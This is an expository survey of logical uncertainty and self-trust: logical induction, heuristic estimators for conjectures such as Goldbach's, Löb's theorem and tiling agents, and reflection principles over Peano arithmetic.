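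Logical induction avoids this outcome by valuing shares in plausible worlds. Either A or ¬A is true in each of these worlds, so a trader's holdings of one share of each are worth at least 1, even if neither sentence is ever proved. An undecidable sentence can therefore keep a positive price. Valuing shares this way makes prices coherent, but it doesn't ensure that they approach the truth. Over PA, for example, the price of α never approaches 1, although α is true. The objection does not refute the claim that an inductor's price is just the probability of a proof, but it still has force against anyone who wants prices to track truth beyond what the theory proves.

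Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh make three other criticisms of logical induction. It takes a formal theory as given, whereas they would like to explain trust in a theory by its success on the market. It does not extend readily beyond formal logic. It also makes no use of the structure of quantified sentences, so it does not connect "some number has F" to its instances as probability theory would. This last criticism is only partly right, because coherence in the limit makes "some number has F" at least as probable as each instance. Logical induction does lack a stronger connection, the Gaifman condition, which no program can even approach for all of arithmetic.

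Settling bets by checking larger and larger finite ranges can give the wrong answer. The sentence "there is an x that is at least as large as every y" is false, but it is true whenever x and y range only up to some bound t, because x can be t. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment scheme converges to 1 on every true sentence and to 0 on every false one if the sentences include the fourth level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The result already holds for the second level. Let G be the Π2 sentence "for every m there is a later day on which the payment for G is below 1/2". Under such a scheme, if G is true, its payment must approach 1, which makes G false. If G is false, its payment must approach 0, which makes G true.

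Their proposal is to bet on a game. It adapts Hintikka's account of truth, in which a verifier defends a sentence and a falsifier attacks it:

1. For "there is an x with F(x)", the verifier picks a finite set of numbers, and play continues with the claim that at least one of them has F.
2. For "every x has F(x)", the falsifier picks a finite set of numbers, and play continues with the claim that all of them have F.
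3. When only a checkable statement remains, the verifier wins 1 if it is true, and the falsifier wins 1 if it is false.

A share in a sentence is the right to play the verifier. For the twin prime conjecture, the falsifier might name 1,000, and the holder of the share could answer with the pair 1,019 and 1,021. The holder can always find an answer by a simple search if the conjecture is true, but if it is false, the falsifier wins by naming a number beyond the last pair. The market needs no deductive process. A program that trades and plays according to the proofs of PA would be one participant among many. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that the wealth such a program can earn might measure the strength of the theory.

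Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call a sentence true in a constructive sense if some program can play the verifier and win against every opposing program. A sentence can be true in the ordinary sense without meeting this condition. For example, PA proves "For every program there is a time by which it has halted, if it ever halts", so the sentence's price in a logical inductor over PA approaches 1. But a program playing the verifier would have to name such a time for any program the falsifier chose, which would solve the halting problem. No program can win as verifier, and none can win as falsifier either, so they have no result about the price of this sentence.

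Their main theorem is that the price of every constructively true sentence converges to 1, and that of every constructively false sentence to 0. This cannot hold as stated for a market that a program can run. For every Π2 sentence, one side has a winning program, which runs a search if the sentence is true and gives a fixed counterexample if it is false. The prices would therefore converge to the truth value of every Π2 sentence, but the argument using the sentence G, with prices in place of payments, rules this out.

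The gap in the proof seems to come from a rule that lets players pass. The rule gives them time to compute their moves, but it also lets a falsifier who cannot win pass forever, so the holder of a true sentence never collects. A deadline for each move would prevent this, but then a holder who needed longer to find a move would lose on a true sentence.

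## Estimating a single conjecture by heuristic argument

The guarantees of logical induction apply to infinite sequences of sentences, so they don't determine how confident to be in a single conjecture today. Mathematicians still judge how likely individual conjectures are. In 1951 Gödel considered the claim that for every n above 1, at least one digit of pi between the n-th and the n²-th is not 0. He wrote that its probability converges toward 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. In a later commentary, George Boolos doubted whether it makes sense to ask what this probability is after a million successful checks, or when it first exceeds 0.999. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, discusses both remarks and asks whether there are right and wrong ways to assign such probabilities.

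Boolos's second question can be answered if we assume that the digits of pi behave like random ones. There are n² − n − 1 digits strictly between the n-th and the n²-th, so the chance that they are all 0 is $10^{-(n^2-n-1)}$. For n = 2, the only digit to check is the third decimal, which is 1. The chance is $10^{-5}$ for n = 3 and $10^{-11}$ for n = 4, and the later terms are negligible. After checking n = 2, we can therefore put the probability of Gödel's claim at about 0.99999. However, the digits of pi are not random, and it is not obvious what justifies treating them as random in this calculation.

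### Grading a method rather than an answer

MacFie measures an agent's uncertainty about a mathematical statement by the odds at which it would bet, and grades the resulting probability with a scoring rule such as the squared distance from the truth value. This grading doesn't work for a single question, because a program that prints "1" gets a perfect score on any true conjecture without reasoning about it.

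MacFie therefore grades methods on whole classes of questions. Grading by the worst case is useless, because a method that can't solve every question does best by always answering 1/2. The alternative is to average the score over a distribution of questions, which someone has to choose. Gödel's claim belongs both to the class of claims about digits of pi and to the class of Π1 sentences that mathematicians have found interesting. The best method for one class may give the claim a different probability than the best method for the other.

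In a 1993 prediction, Doron Zeilberger imagined a paper from about 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability larger than 0.99999. MacFie suspects that such a figure would always be partly subjective, and adds that errors would build up as mathematicians relied on each other's results. For example, if an argument uses 100 independent results, each with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%.

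### The presumption of independence

Many heuristic arguments in number theory rest on one rule, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to make precise. If we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we estimate

$$P(A \wedge B) \approx P(A)\,P(B),$$

and revise the estimate if an argument later shows a relation. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same rule in 2012.

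The prime number theorem implies that about one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are treated as independent, there should be about N/ln²N twin prime pairs up to N. This grows without limit, so this assumption gives the twin prime conjecture probability 1. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers the chance somewhat, and all known relations together raise the estimated count by about 30%.

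The heuristic derives its estimate from the definition of a prime rather than by extrapolating from a count of known twin primes, so it would give the same answer to someone who had never seen a twin prime. Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would not initially account for the force of such an argument. It would learn to rely on arguments of this kind only after they had made good predictions.

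The same calculation for x and x + 1 also predicts about N/ln²N pairs of primes. In fact there is only one pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The rule gave probability 1 to a false statement, and this one further argument reversed it. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two sources of error. The first is chance. The rule predicts about one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or three would not be surprising. The second is defeasibility, the possibility that a new argument will overturn the estimate. The rule's probabilities account for chance but not for defeasibility.

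### Goldbach's conjecture

Suppose that each number m is prime with probability 1/ln m, independently of the others. An even number N is the sum of two positive whole numbers in N/2 ways. In each of them, both numbers are prime with probability at least 1/ln²N, because smaller numbers are more often prime. The expected number of ways to write N as a sum of two primes is therefore at least about

$$R(N) = \frac{N}{2\ln^2 N}.$$

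Computer searches have confirmed the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸. For N = 4 × 10¹⁸, ln N is about 42.83 and its square about 1,835, so R(N) is about 1.09 × 10¹⁵. The chance that N has no such representation at all is about

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\ln^2 N}\right)^{N/2} \approx e^{-R(N)} \approx 10^{-4.7\times 10^{14}}.$$

The expected number of counterexamples above the bound is the sum of these chances over all larger even numbers. Near the bound, each chance is about 0.05% smaller than the one before, so the sum is roughly 1,900 times its first term. This adds only about 3 to an exponent of minus 470 trillion. (Adding up the chances does not require that different even numbers fail independently, since expected values always add.)

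Known relations among the primes make counterexamples even less likely. If p is odd, so is N − p, which doubles the estimate. For an odd prime r that does not divide N, the requirement that r divide neither p nor N − p lowers the estimate slightly, as it does for twin primes. If r divides N, then r divides both p and N − p or neither, and the estimate rises. Together these corrections multiply R(N) by at least 1.32 for every even N, and by about 1.76 for 4 × 10¹⁸ because it is divisible by 5.

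The argument would be much weaker without the computer search, because almost all of the risk of a counterexample is among small numbers, where the search has ruled it out. The crude formula $e^{-R(N)}$, applied to every even number from 10 upward, predicts about 13 counterexamples, nearly all of them below 500. The doubling for odd numbers reduces this to fewer than three.

### Cubes that never add up

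Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, provides a test of the method. It states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers for any n above 2. Christiano and colleagues fix a and consider b up to a. There are $a^n$ numbers between $a^n$ and $2a^n$. Of these, $a$ have the form $a^n + b^n$, and about $(2^{1/n} - 1)a$ are n-th powers. If the two properties are unrelated, the expected number of solutions for this a is

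$$\frac{a \cdot (2^{1/n}-1)\,a}{a^n} = \frac{2^{1/n}-1}{a^{\,n-2}}.$$

For n = 4 the sum over all a is finite, and the chance of any solution comes to 2.8%. Further arguments then revise it:

| Argument added | Chance of a solution for n = 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| Dividing a solution by a common factor gives a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
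| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

Some revisions raise the estimated chance and others lower it. Checking a modest number of further cases lowers it to about 0.01%, because the expected number of solutions falls quickly as *a* grows.

For n = 3, the expected number of solutions for each a is about 0.26/a. The sum of these terms grows without limit, so the rule gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many solutions. But the sum grows very slowly, reaching about one for a up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds no solutions, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so the search suggests a problem but doesn't establish one.

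The problem is that solutions for different values of a are related. A formula known for centuries turns any solution into a larger one that is not a multiple of it. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

The rule did better on a similar question. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$ has no solutions either, whereas the rule predicts infinitely many, but very sparse, solutions. Noam Elkies refuted Euler's conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

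The Goldbach estimate has a far wider margin than the estimate for cubes. A relation that removed three expected solutions reversed the conclusion about cubes, but a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture above the bound would need a relation that removed more than 10¹⁵ expected representations. Even a wide margin can fail, because the relation between x and x + 1 removes any number of expected pairs. But a relation that strong would probably have had visible effects among the even numbers already checked.

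### What a formal estimator should satisfy

Christiano and colleagues want a counterpart of a proof checker for heuristic arguments, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical expression X and a set Π of arguments, and returns a best guess $\tilde{E}(X \mid \Pi)$. For a sentence, X is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise. The program does not look for arguments itself, and it always returns a number, even if Π is empty. They list six requirements:

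1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Estimates are linear: $\tilde{E}(aX + bY \mid \Pi) = a\,\tilde{E}(X \mid \Pi) + b\,\tilde{E}(Y \mid \Pi)$.
3. The estimator respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments Π contains.
4. Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
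6. If Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then $\tilde{E}(XY \mid \Pi) = \tilde{E}(X \mid \Pi)\,\tilde{E}(Y \mid \Pi)$.

The fourth and sixth requirements are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason". In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the intended behaviour of a heuristic estimator with the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Before computing any of these digits, the estimator should put their sum at 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. After all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate is the exact sum, 78.

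They add a principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One way to state it is that for any subset Π′ of Π,

$$\tilde{E}\bigl(\tilde{E}(X \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\bigr) = \tilde{E}(X \mid \Pi').$$

For example, before the estimator is given the proof about √101, its guess at its next estimate should be 90. A program could satisfy this equation trivially by recognising expressions of this form and copying the right-hand side. The equation also barely constrains estimates for simple inputs, because even its simplest instances contain the estimator's own code.

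### Conflicts between the requirements

A valid argument can make an estimate worse if the estimator responds to proofs in the ordinary way. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, with estimates of 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate of A + B + C from 0 to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate away from the true value. Someone who chooses which arguments the estimator sees can exploit this, much as Demski's troll exploits a reasoner that updates on theorems.

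An estimator also cannot have, for every true sentence, a set of arguments that keeps its estimate near 1 no matter what arguments are added. Suppose it could, and let S be a sentence stating that no set of arguments does this for S. If S is true, then by assumption some set does, which makes S false. So S must be false, which means that some set of arguments keeps the estimate of S near 1. Since ¬S is true, another set keeps the estimate of ¬S near 1. Given both sets, the estimator would put both estimates near 1, but linearity requires them to add up to 1.

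A third conflict appears in the best general method that Christiano and colleagues had in 2022. Their method, cumulant propagation, follows a calculation step by step, keeps track of selected statistical relations between the intermediate quantities and sets all the others to zero. It meets every requirement except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9, and the method has not tracked the covariance of X with Z. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as

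$$1 + 4 + 1 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2(0) = -1.2,$$

although a square cannot be negative. Replacing negative estimates with 0 would violate linearity, because the estimates of the separate terms still add up to −1.2. A better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. Finding good defaults for pairs of quantities takes polynomial time. For relations among many quantities at once, they knew of no method that avoids an exponential slowdown.

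The 2024 paper tests a more concrete form of the principle about errors. Under this form, an estimator's error must average to zero over a given distribution of problems and be uncorrelated with each of several simpler predictors. Linear regression meets both conditions in principle, but the best weights for combining the predictors can be very hard to find.

The paper shows this for a quantity that is the sum of very many terms. The terms are uncorrelated, and each predictor adds up some of them. For two predictors with six terms each, regression gives each a weight of 1 if they share no terms and 3/4 if they share two, so the right weights depend on the size of the overlap. Two predictors can be quick to evaluate even though they contain exponentially many terms, but Christiano and colleagues prove that computing their overlap is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions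 of an arbitrary logical formula. They conjecture that no other efficient way of combining the predictors works either.

Their second test case is the permanent of a matrix, the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. Regression on three simple predictors gives an estimator that meets the condition on errors, but it sometimes returns a negative number for a matrix whose entries are all positive. A natural alternative avoids the negative numbers but fails the condition. They conclude that this way of making the principle precise is unlikely to succeed. None of these results proves that the six original requirements are incompatible.

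### Average error over many questions

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, takes the route that MacFie recommends and grades a fast program by its average performance. Let f(x) be the correct answer to question x, and let $D_k$ be a probability distribution over questions of size k. In outline, a polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if for every other polynomial-time program Q,

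$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\bigl[(P(x)-f(x))^2\bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\bigl[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\bigr] + \varepsilon(k),$$

where ε(k) shrinks to 0 as k grows. P may make large errors, provided that no other fast program makes noticeably smaller ones on average.

A simple case is an eavesdropper who tries to predict the next bit of a pseudorandom generator from the earlier bits x. A program that always answers 1/2 has an average squared error of exactly 1/4. If some fast program Q had an error of 1/4 − δ, the eavesdropper could guess "1" with probability Q(x) and be right with probability at least 1/2 + δ. For a secure generator, δ must therefore shrink to 0 as the seed length k grows, so the constant answer 1/2 is optimal in the limit.

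Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist under certain conditions. Some conditions are needed, because the following problem has no optimal estimator. It has one yes-or-no question of each size, and a size is in class j if 2 divides it exactly j times. For each size n in class j, take the next program from a list in which every program appears infinitely often, run it on the question for $n^j$ steps, and make the correct answer "no" if its output is above 1/2 and "yes" otherwise. Any polynomial-time program finishes within $n^j$ steps for some j and all large n, so its squared error is at least 1/4 on infinitely many questions in class j. Another polynomial-time program can answer every question in that class correctly by repeating the construction, so the first program is not optimal.

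The definition of an optimal estimator allows any estimate for Goldbach's conjecture alone, because changing the estimate for a single statement makes no difference in the limit. A heuristic estimator must base its estimate on arguments about that particular conjecture, but nobody yet has a satisfactory formal standard for those arguments.

### What the number is a probability of

Within the random model, the Goldbach figure is an ordinary probability. It is the chance that every even number above 4 × 10¹⁸ is the sum of two members of a set drawn at random, where each number m is included with probability 1/ln m. The primes are one particular set, and the figure applies to them only if the model omits no relation among them that matters to the conjecture.

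A price for a bet has to allow for such a relation. Let c be the chance of a counterexample in the random model, q the probability that an important relation has been overlooked, and s the probability that the conjecture is true if there is one. The price is then

$$(1-q)(1-c) + q\,s.$$

With q = 0.001 and s = 0.5, for example, the probability is 0.9995, and c is far too small to affect it. A probability above 0.99999, as in Zeilberger's imagined paper, would require q(1 − s) to be below 0.00001. The calculation with primes does not give a value for q or s.

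The natural evidence for q is how often similar arguments have failed. Christiano and colleagues (2022) sampled Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that more than 75% of the conjectures have a heuristic argument that they would find convincing. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, and only settled problems can show how often such arguments are right. For example, the first estimate was wrong for the equation for cubes but right for Euler's equation. But someone has to decide which settled problems resemble Goldbach's conjecture, so estimating q again raises MacFie's problem of choosing a class of questions.

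For consistency statements, even c is in doubt. A theory has infinitely many proofs, and if each has some independent chance of ending in 0 = 1, almost surely one of them does. Christiano and colleagues raise this problem for standard set theory. They reply that its axioms describe sets built up in stages, rather than being an arbitrary list. This is a reason to expect that the theory has a model and is therefore consistent, but they don't know how a formal estimator should weigh it.

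## Trusting proofs by a reasoner as strong as oneself

A theory's consistency matters most to someone who has to rely on its proofs without reading them. Suppose an agent acts on a statement only if it has a proof of it in T, a consistent, effectively axiomatised theory that extends PA. Its assistant also works in T but searches much faster. The agent can check line by line any proof the assistant hands over. It can also accept a statement if the assistant only reports, truthfully, that it has found a proof, because the proof exists and the agent could have found it too, so accepting the report only saves time.

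Approving proofs in advance is harder. The agent may have to decide today whether to let the assistant act tomorrow on whatever it proves. To allow this, the agent needs to know that any action the assistant proves safe really is safe. Let □A be the arithmetical sentence "T proves A". Because the agent acts only on proofs, T must prove □A → A for every safety claim A that the assistant might prove. These implications are instances of a reflection principle, according to which whatever a given system proves is correct.

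### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T proves such an implication only when it is of no use: if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. The proof relies on three facts about provability:

- (a) If T proves B, then T proves □B, because it can check the proof.
- (b) T proves that if □(B → C) and □B, then □C.
- (c) T proves □B → □□B, which is fact (a) carried out inside T.

Self-reference also gives a sentence S for which T proves

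$$S \leftrightarrow (\Box S \rightarrow A).$$

In words, S states "if T proves this sentence, then A". Suppose that T proves □A → A.

1. T proves S → (□S → A), which is half of the equivalence.
2. By (a), T proves that it proves the sentence in step 1. Applying (b) twice, T proves □S → (□□S → □A).
3. By (c), □S already implies □□S, so T proves □S → □A.
4. Combining this with the assumption □A → A, T proves □S → A.
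5. This is the right side of the equivalence, so T proves S.
6. By (a), T proves □S.
7. By steps 4 and 6, T proves A.

Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that Löb's theorem is essentially Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applied to PA + ¬A. If PA proves □A → A, then PA + ¬A proves that PA does not prove A, which is equivalent to proving that PA + ¬A is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so PA + ¬A is inconsistent and PA proves A.

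For example, a proof in PA of "if PA proves the twin prime conjecture, then the conjecture is true" would yield a proof of the conjecture. If A is 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent T does not prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which is a statement of T's consistency. In general, T proves □A → A only for those A that it already proves, so a consistent T cannot prove □A → A for every A.

However, for each particular number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of A, then A". If n does code such a proof, T proves A, and if it doesn't, T proves that it doesn't. Logicians call this the small reflection principle. It covers each specific proof, but not the general claim about all proofs.

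### Agents that build other agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 for agents that build or modify agents. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their draft paper, describes "tiling" agents as those whose decision systems approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats.

In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only if it proves in T that the action is safe. Suppose the action is building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent can prove that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves "b is safe". To conclude that b is safe, the agent also needs to prove that if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves that b is safe. The agent would therefore need a proof of safety for every action the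 successor might consider, including the dangerous ones.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require that an agent be able to approve a successor without knowing its exact future actions, a requirement they name after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. This excludes the solution of avoiding the problem by predicting exactly what the successor will do and checking each step. A chess programmer, for instance, can be confident that a program will beat her without being able to predict its moves. If she could predict them all, she could play as well as the program. Similarly, an agent that could work out everything its successor would prove would have little reason to build it.

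The agent may not approve the successor just because they share a decision rule, either. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want the agent to judge the successor's actions by their consequences, as it would any other event. A rule that approved only copies would also prevent later generations from improving their logic.

Löb's theorem does allow a successor with a weaker theory. For example, suppose three agents look after a reservoir, and "opening the valve is safe" means that a certain computable model of the reservoir never overflows. This is a Π1 sentence, and PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, so the agents only need to know that each other's theories are consistent. As before, α is "PA is consistent" and β is "PA together with α is consistent".

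| Agent | What it does | Theory it uses | What it must prove about the next agent's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builds agent 2 | PA + β | PA + α is consistent |
| 2 | Builds agent 3 | PA + α | PA is consistent |
| 3 | Opens the valve | PA | Nothing |

Agent 2 doesn't know when agent 3 will open the valve, but it can reason that agent 3 will do so only after PA has proved that opening it is safe, and that PA, being consistent, proves no false Π1 sentences. Agent 1 can approve agent 2 by the same argument with PA + α in place of PA. If agent 1 also used PA + α, it would have to prove the consistency of its own theory.

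Agent 3 could build a fourth agent only if that agent used a theory that PA proves consistent, such as PA with induction restricted to formulas below some level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Each further generation would have less induction, until none was left. A designer who wants a thousand generations can start a thousand levels above PA, but has to choose the number in advance. Starting with all the finite levels together doesn't remove the limit, because the first agent must give its successor some particular level, and each later agent must use a lower one.

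The same problem arises for an agent that never builds anything, since its future self is also a successor whose proofs it has not seen. Letting agents trust their own theory can lead them to neglect their goals. An agent whose only goal is that somebody eventually presses a button might consider leaving it to an identical copy tomorrow. The copy will take an action only after proving that it leads to the button being pressed, and it can always find such an action because it can press the button itself. If the agent trusts whatever the copy proves, it can conclude that waiting is fine. The copy and every later copy then reason the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

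### Two partial ways out

The first is a countdown from a number that may not exist. Let PA₀ be PA, and let PAₖ₊₁ be PAₖ together with "PAₖ is consistent". The n-th agent uses the theory Tₙ, which consists of PA and the axiom

"if x is the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, and x is at least n, then PAₓ₋ₙ is consistent".

If set theory is in fact consistent, Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ by considering two cases:

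1. Suppose set theory is consistent. It proves all the axioms of Tₙ₊₁, so Tₙ₊₁ is consistent too.
2. Suppose set theory is inconsistent, and x codes the smallest contradiction. Tₙ can check that no number up to n does so, and therefore that x is larger than n. Given x, the extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁ says only that PAₓ₋ₙ₋₁ is consistent. All of Tₙ₊₁ is then contained in PAₓ₋ₙ, which is consistent by the extra axiom of Tₙ.

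Each agent can therefore approve the next, and the chain can continue forever. But each successor still has a weaker theory than the agent that built it. The argument also covers only Π1 safety claims, because it establishes only consistency. No agent in the chain can prove that every later agent will be able to approve its successor, since that would amount to proving set theory consistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the second way out parametric polymorphism. It lets all generations use the same theory, $T_\kappa$, which adds to PA a constant κ for an unspecified natural number. For each formula A(κ), the theory has the axiom

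$$\Box_{\kappa} A(\kappa) \wedge \kappa > 0 \;\rightarrow\; A(\kappa - 1),$$

where $\Box_{\kappa}$ means "$T_\kappa$ proves". On day t, an agent must prove that its action causes no disaster up to day t + κ. Suppose κ is 5. Today's agent, on day 0, needs safety up to day 5. Tomorrow's agent will need a proof of safety up to day 6, and today's agent may rely on that proof with κ reduced by one, which gives safety up to day 5. That is exactly what it needs. If κ is 0, it only has to check its own action today.

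This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because $T_\kappa$ can't prove that κ is above 0. If it could, it would also prove its own consistency. As a result, however, the agent can pursue only goals that it can state up to a horizon κ, although nothing in the world corresponds to this horizon. If its successor proves the twin prime conjecture, which doesn't mention κ, the agent can conclude only that the conjecture is true if κ is above 0. The agent can let its successor manage the reservoir, but can't generally rely on it for pure mathematics.

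Later work mostly drops the requirement of proof. For example, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximize expected utility.

### Adding soundness as an axiom

Instead of giving a successor less, one can give the first agent more. The obvious addition to T is the claim that everything T proves is true. No single sentence of arithmetic can state this, because arithmetical truth is undefinable, but infinitely many sentences can take its place. Local reflection consists of □A → A for every sentence A. Uniform reflection also covers formulas with a variable:

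$$\forall x\,\bigl(\Box A(x) \rightarrow A(x)\bigr) \quad \text{for every formula } A(x).$$

Uniform reflection is stronger because it lets a reasoner infer the general statement from "T proves every instance". PA proves that PA proves every sentence of the form "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". With uniform reflection, the reasoner can conclude that no number codes such a proof, which is α.

As *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) notes, adding reflection to a consistent theory always gives a proper extension, since the theory did not prove its own consistency. Soundness matters more than consistency here. PA together with ¬α is consistent, but it proves that PA is inconsistent, so adding its own consistency as an axiom produces a contradiction. If T is sound, the extended theory is sound as well, and one can repeat the step. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*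 (2016) describes the version with consistency statements, which gives a sequence of ever stronger theories $T^0, T^1, T^2, \dots$, where

$$T^{n+1} = T^n + \text{“}T^n \text{ is consistent”}.$$

Alan Turing continued this process past the finite stages in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. Stage ω combines all the finite stages, stage ω + 1 adds reflection for stage ω, and so on through larger ordinals, the numbers that count stages beyond the finite ones. A program must still be able to list the axioms at each stage, so each theory is effectively axiomatised and, by Rosser's theorem, incomplete.

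Turing nevertheless proved that for every true Π1 sentence, some version of stage ω + 1 over PA proves it. There are different versions because different programs can list the axioms of stage ω, and the reflection principle at the next stage refers to a particular program. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true. The idea of the proof is to use the following program:

1. It lists the axioms of the finite stages one after another, checking more even numbers as it goes.
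2. If it ever finds a counterexample to the conjecture, it adds to its list the axiom "the theory I am listing is consistent".

Since there is no counterexample, the program lists exactly the ordinary axioms of stage ω. But PA proves that if there were a counterexample, the listed theory would contain a statement of its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. The next stage has an axiom stating that the listed theory is consistent, so that stage proves Goldbach's conjecture.

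This proof can't convince anyone who doubts the conjecture, because to know that the program lists only the ordinary axioms, one already has to know that there is no counterexample. No single program works for all true Π1 sentences, as Pakhomov and colleagues point out, because the resulting theory would be a consistent, effectively axiomatised extension of PA that proves all of them, and no such extension exists.

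Turing conjectured that local reflection could reach every arithmetical truth in this way. Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962, but proved that it holds for uniform reflection. His construction needs ordinals up to $\omega^{\omega^{\omega+1}}$. Pakhomov and colleagues reduce this considerably by allowing any computable ordering of the stages. An ordering of type $\omega^n + 1$ then suffices for any true Π$_{2n+1}$ sentence. If the twin prime conjecture is true, some ordering of type ω + 1 therefore yields a proof of it, but this result does not provide a way to find that ordering or recognise that it has the right type. Pakhomov and colleagues describe Feferman's theorem as essentially a negative result, because it shows that the number of stages needed to prove a sentence measures the sentence's strength only if one uses natural ways of naming ordinals.

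Feferman also showed that there is an endless path through the ordinals along which uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), no such path is definable even by a Σ¹₁ formula, which goes beyond arithmetic because it may begin with "there is a set of numbers such that". Feferman emphasized that these results have limited significance for what anyone can know.

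### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

Adding reflection to T requires a justification that T does not provide. Feferman held that someone who accepts T is implicitly committed to more than T proves, and that reflection principles make these commitments explicit. It would seem odd to assert all the theorems of PA while refusing to say that they are true.

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive this conclusion from two apparently modest principles:

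- *Invariance.* If a weak basic theory proves that a fast program can turn any proof in T into a proof in T′ of the same sentence, then accepting T′ involves at least the commitments of accepting T.
- *Reflection.* If the same basic theory proves that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then accepting T commits one to "for every x, A(x)".

Given a theory T and a formula A, they add as new axioms all sentences of the form "if n codes a proof of A(m), then A(m)". T already proves each of these sentences, by the small reflection principle, so by invariance adding them creates no new commitments. Since all the instances are now axioms, the second principle commits one to the general statement that, for every m, if T proves A(m), then A(m). The same argument works for every formula A, which gives uniform reflection.

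The two principles together produce something that T can't prove, but each is harmless on its own. Invariance holds if the commitments of T are just T, and the second principle adds no new arithmetical theorems to theories like PA, whose axioms come from a scheme. A critic can therefore accept that someone who finds a whole scheme of axioms evident should accept the corresponding general statement, but deny that this applies to the enlarged list. T supports the added axioms by a separate proof for each n, and someone who accepts T may not have one reason that covers them all.

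Walter Dean has argued against the general thesis with examples of people who have a principled reason to accept a particular theory and nothing stronger. A finitist, for instance, may accept primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory of elementary calculations with restricted induction, because it needs no assumption about infinite totalities. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy's 1968 work shows how much reflection would add to this position. For any formula A and any number n, the premises "A(0)" and "A(x) always implies A(x + 1)" yield A(n) after n steps. The weak theory can prove that these derivations exist for every n, so uniform reflection turns them into the induction axiom for A. A finitist who accepted uniform reflection would therefore be committed to all of PA, including induction for formulas that quantify over all numbers, which finitists want to avoid.

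Leon Horsten takes a position between these two. He thinks that by reflecting on a theory one already accepts, one can arrive at a warranted belief in its consistency, although the reflection does not justify that belief in the way a proof would. This fits mathematical practice better than a strict commitment does, since mathematicians who use PA generally believe α, but few could explain why without appealing to set theory or to the truth of the axioms.

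Even the strongest version of the thesis gives an agent only part of what it needs to delegate. An agent that accepts PA would be committed to PA plus uniform reflection, and could approve an assistant that uses PA. Łełyk and Nicolai also let commitments generate further commitments, through transfinitely many stages. But by Löb's theorem, no consistent theory at any stage can prove its own reflection principle, so an agent that uses one of these theories still can't approve an assistant that uses the same one.

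### Trust that stays outside the logic

A LessWrong post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, objects that the problem rests on a mistaken idea of trust. In the tiling setting, trusting another agent's reasoning means proving formally that its conclusions will be true. But anyone who applies a logic L to the world has to believe that L is sound, even though L doesn't prove it. The post calls this a metalogical belief, which belongs outside L because it concerns the relation between formulas and the things they describe.

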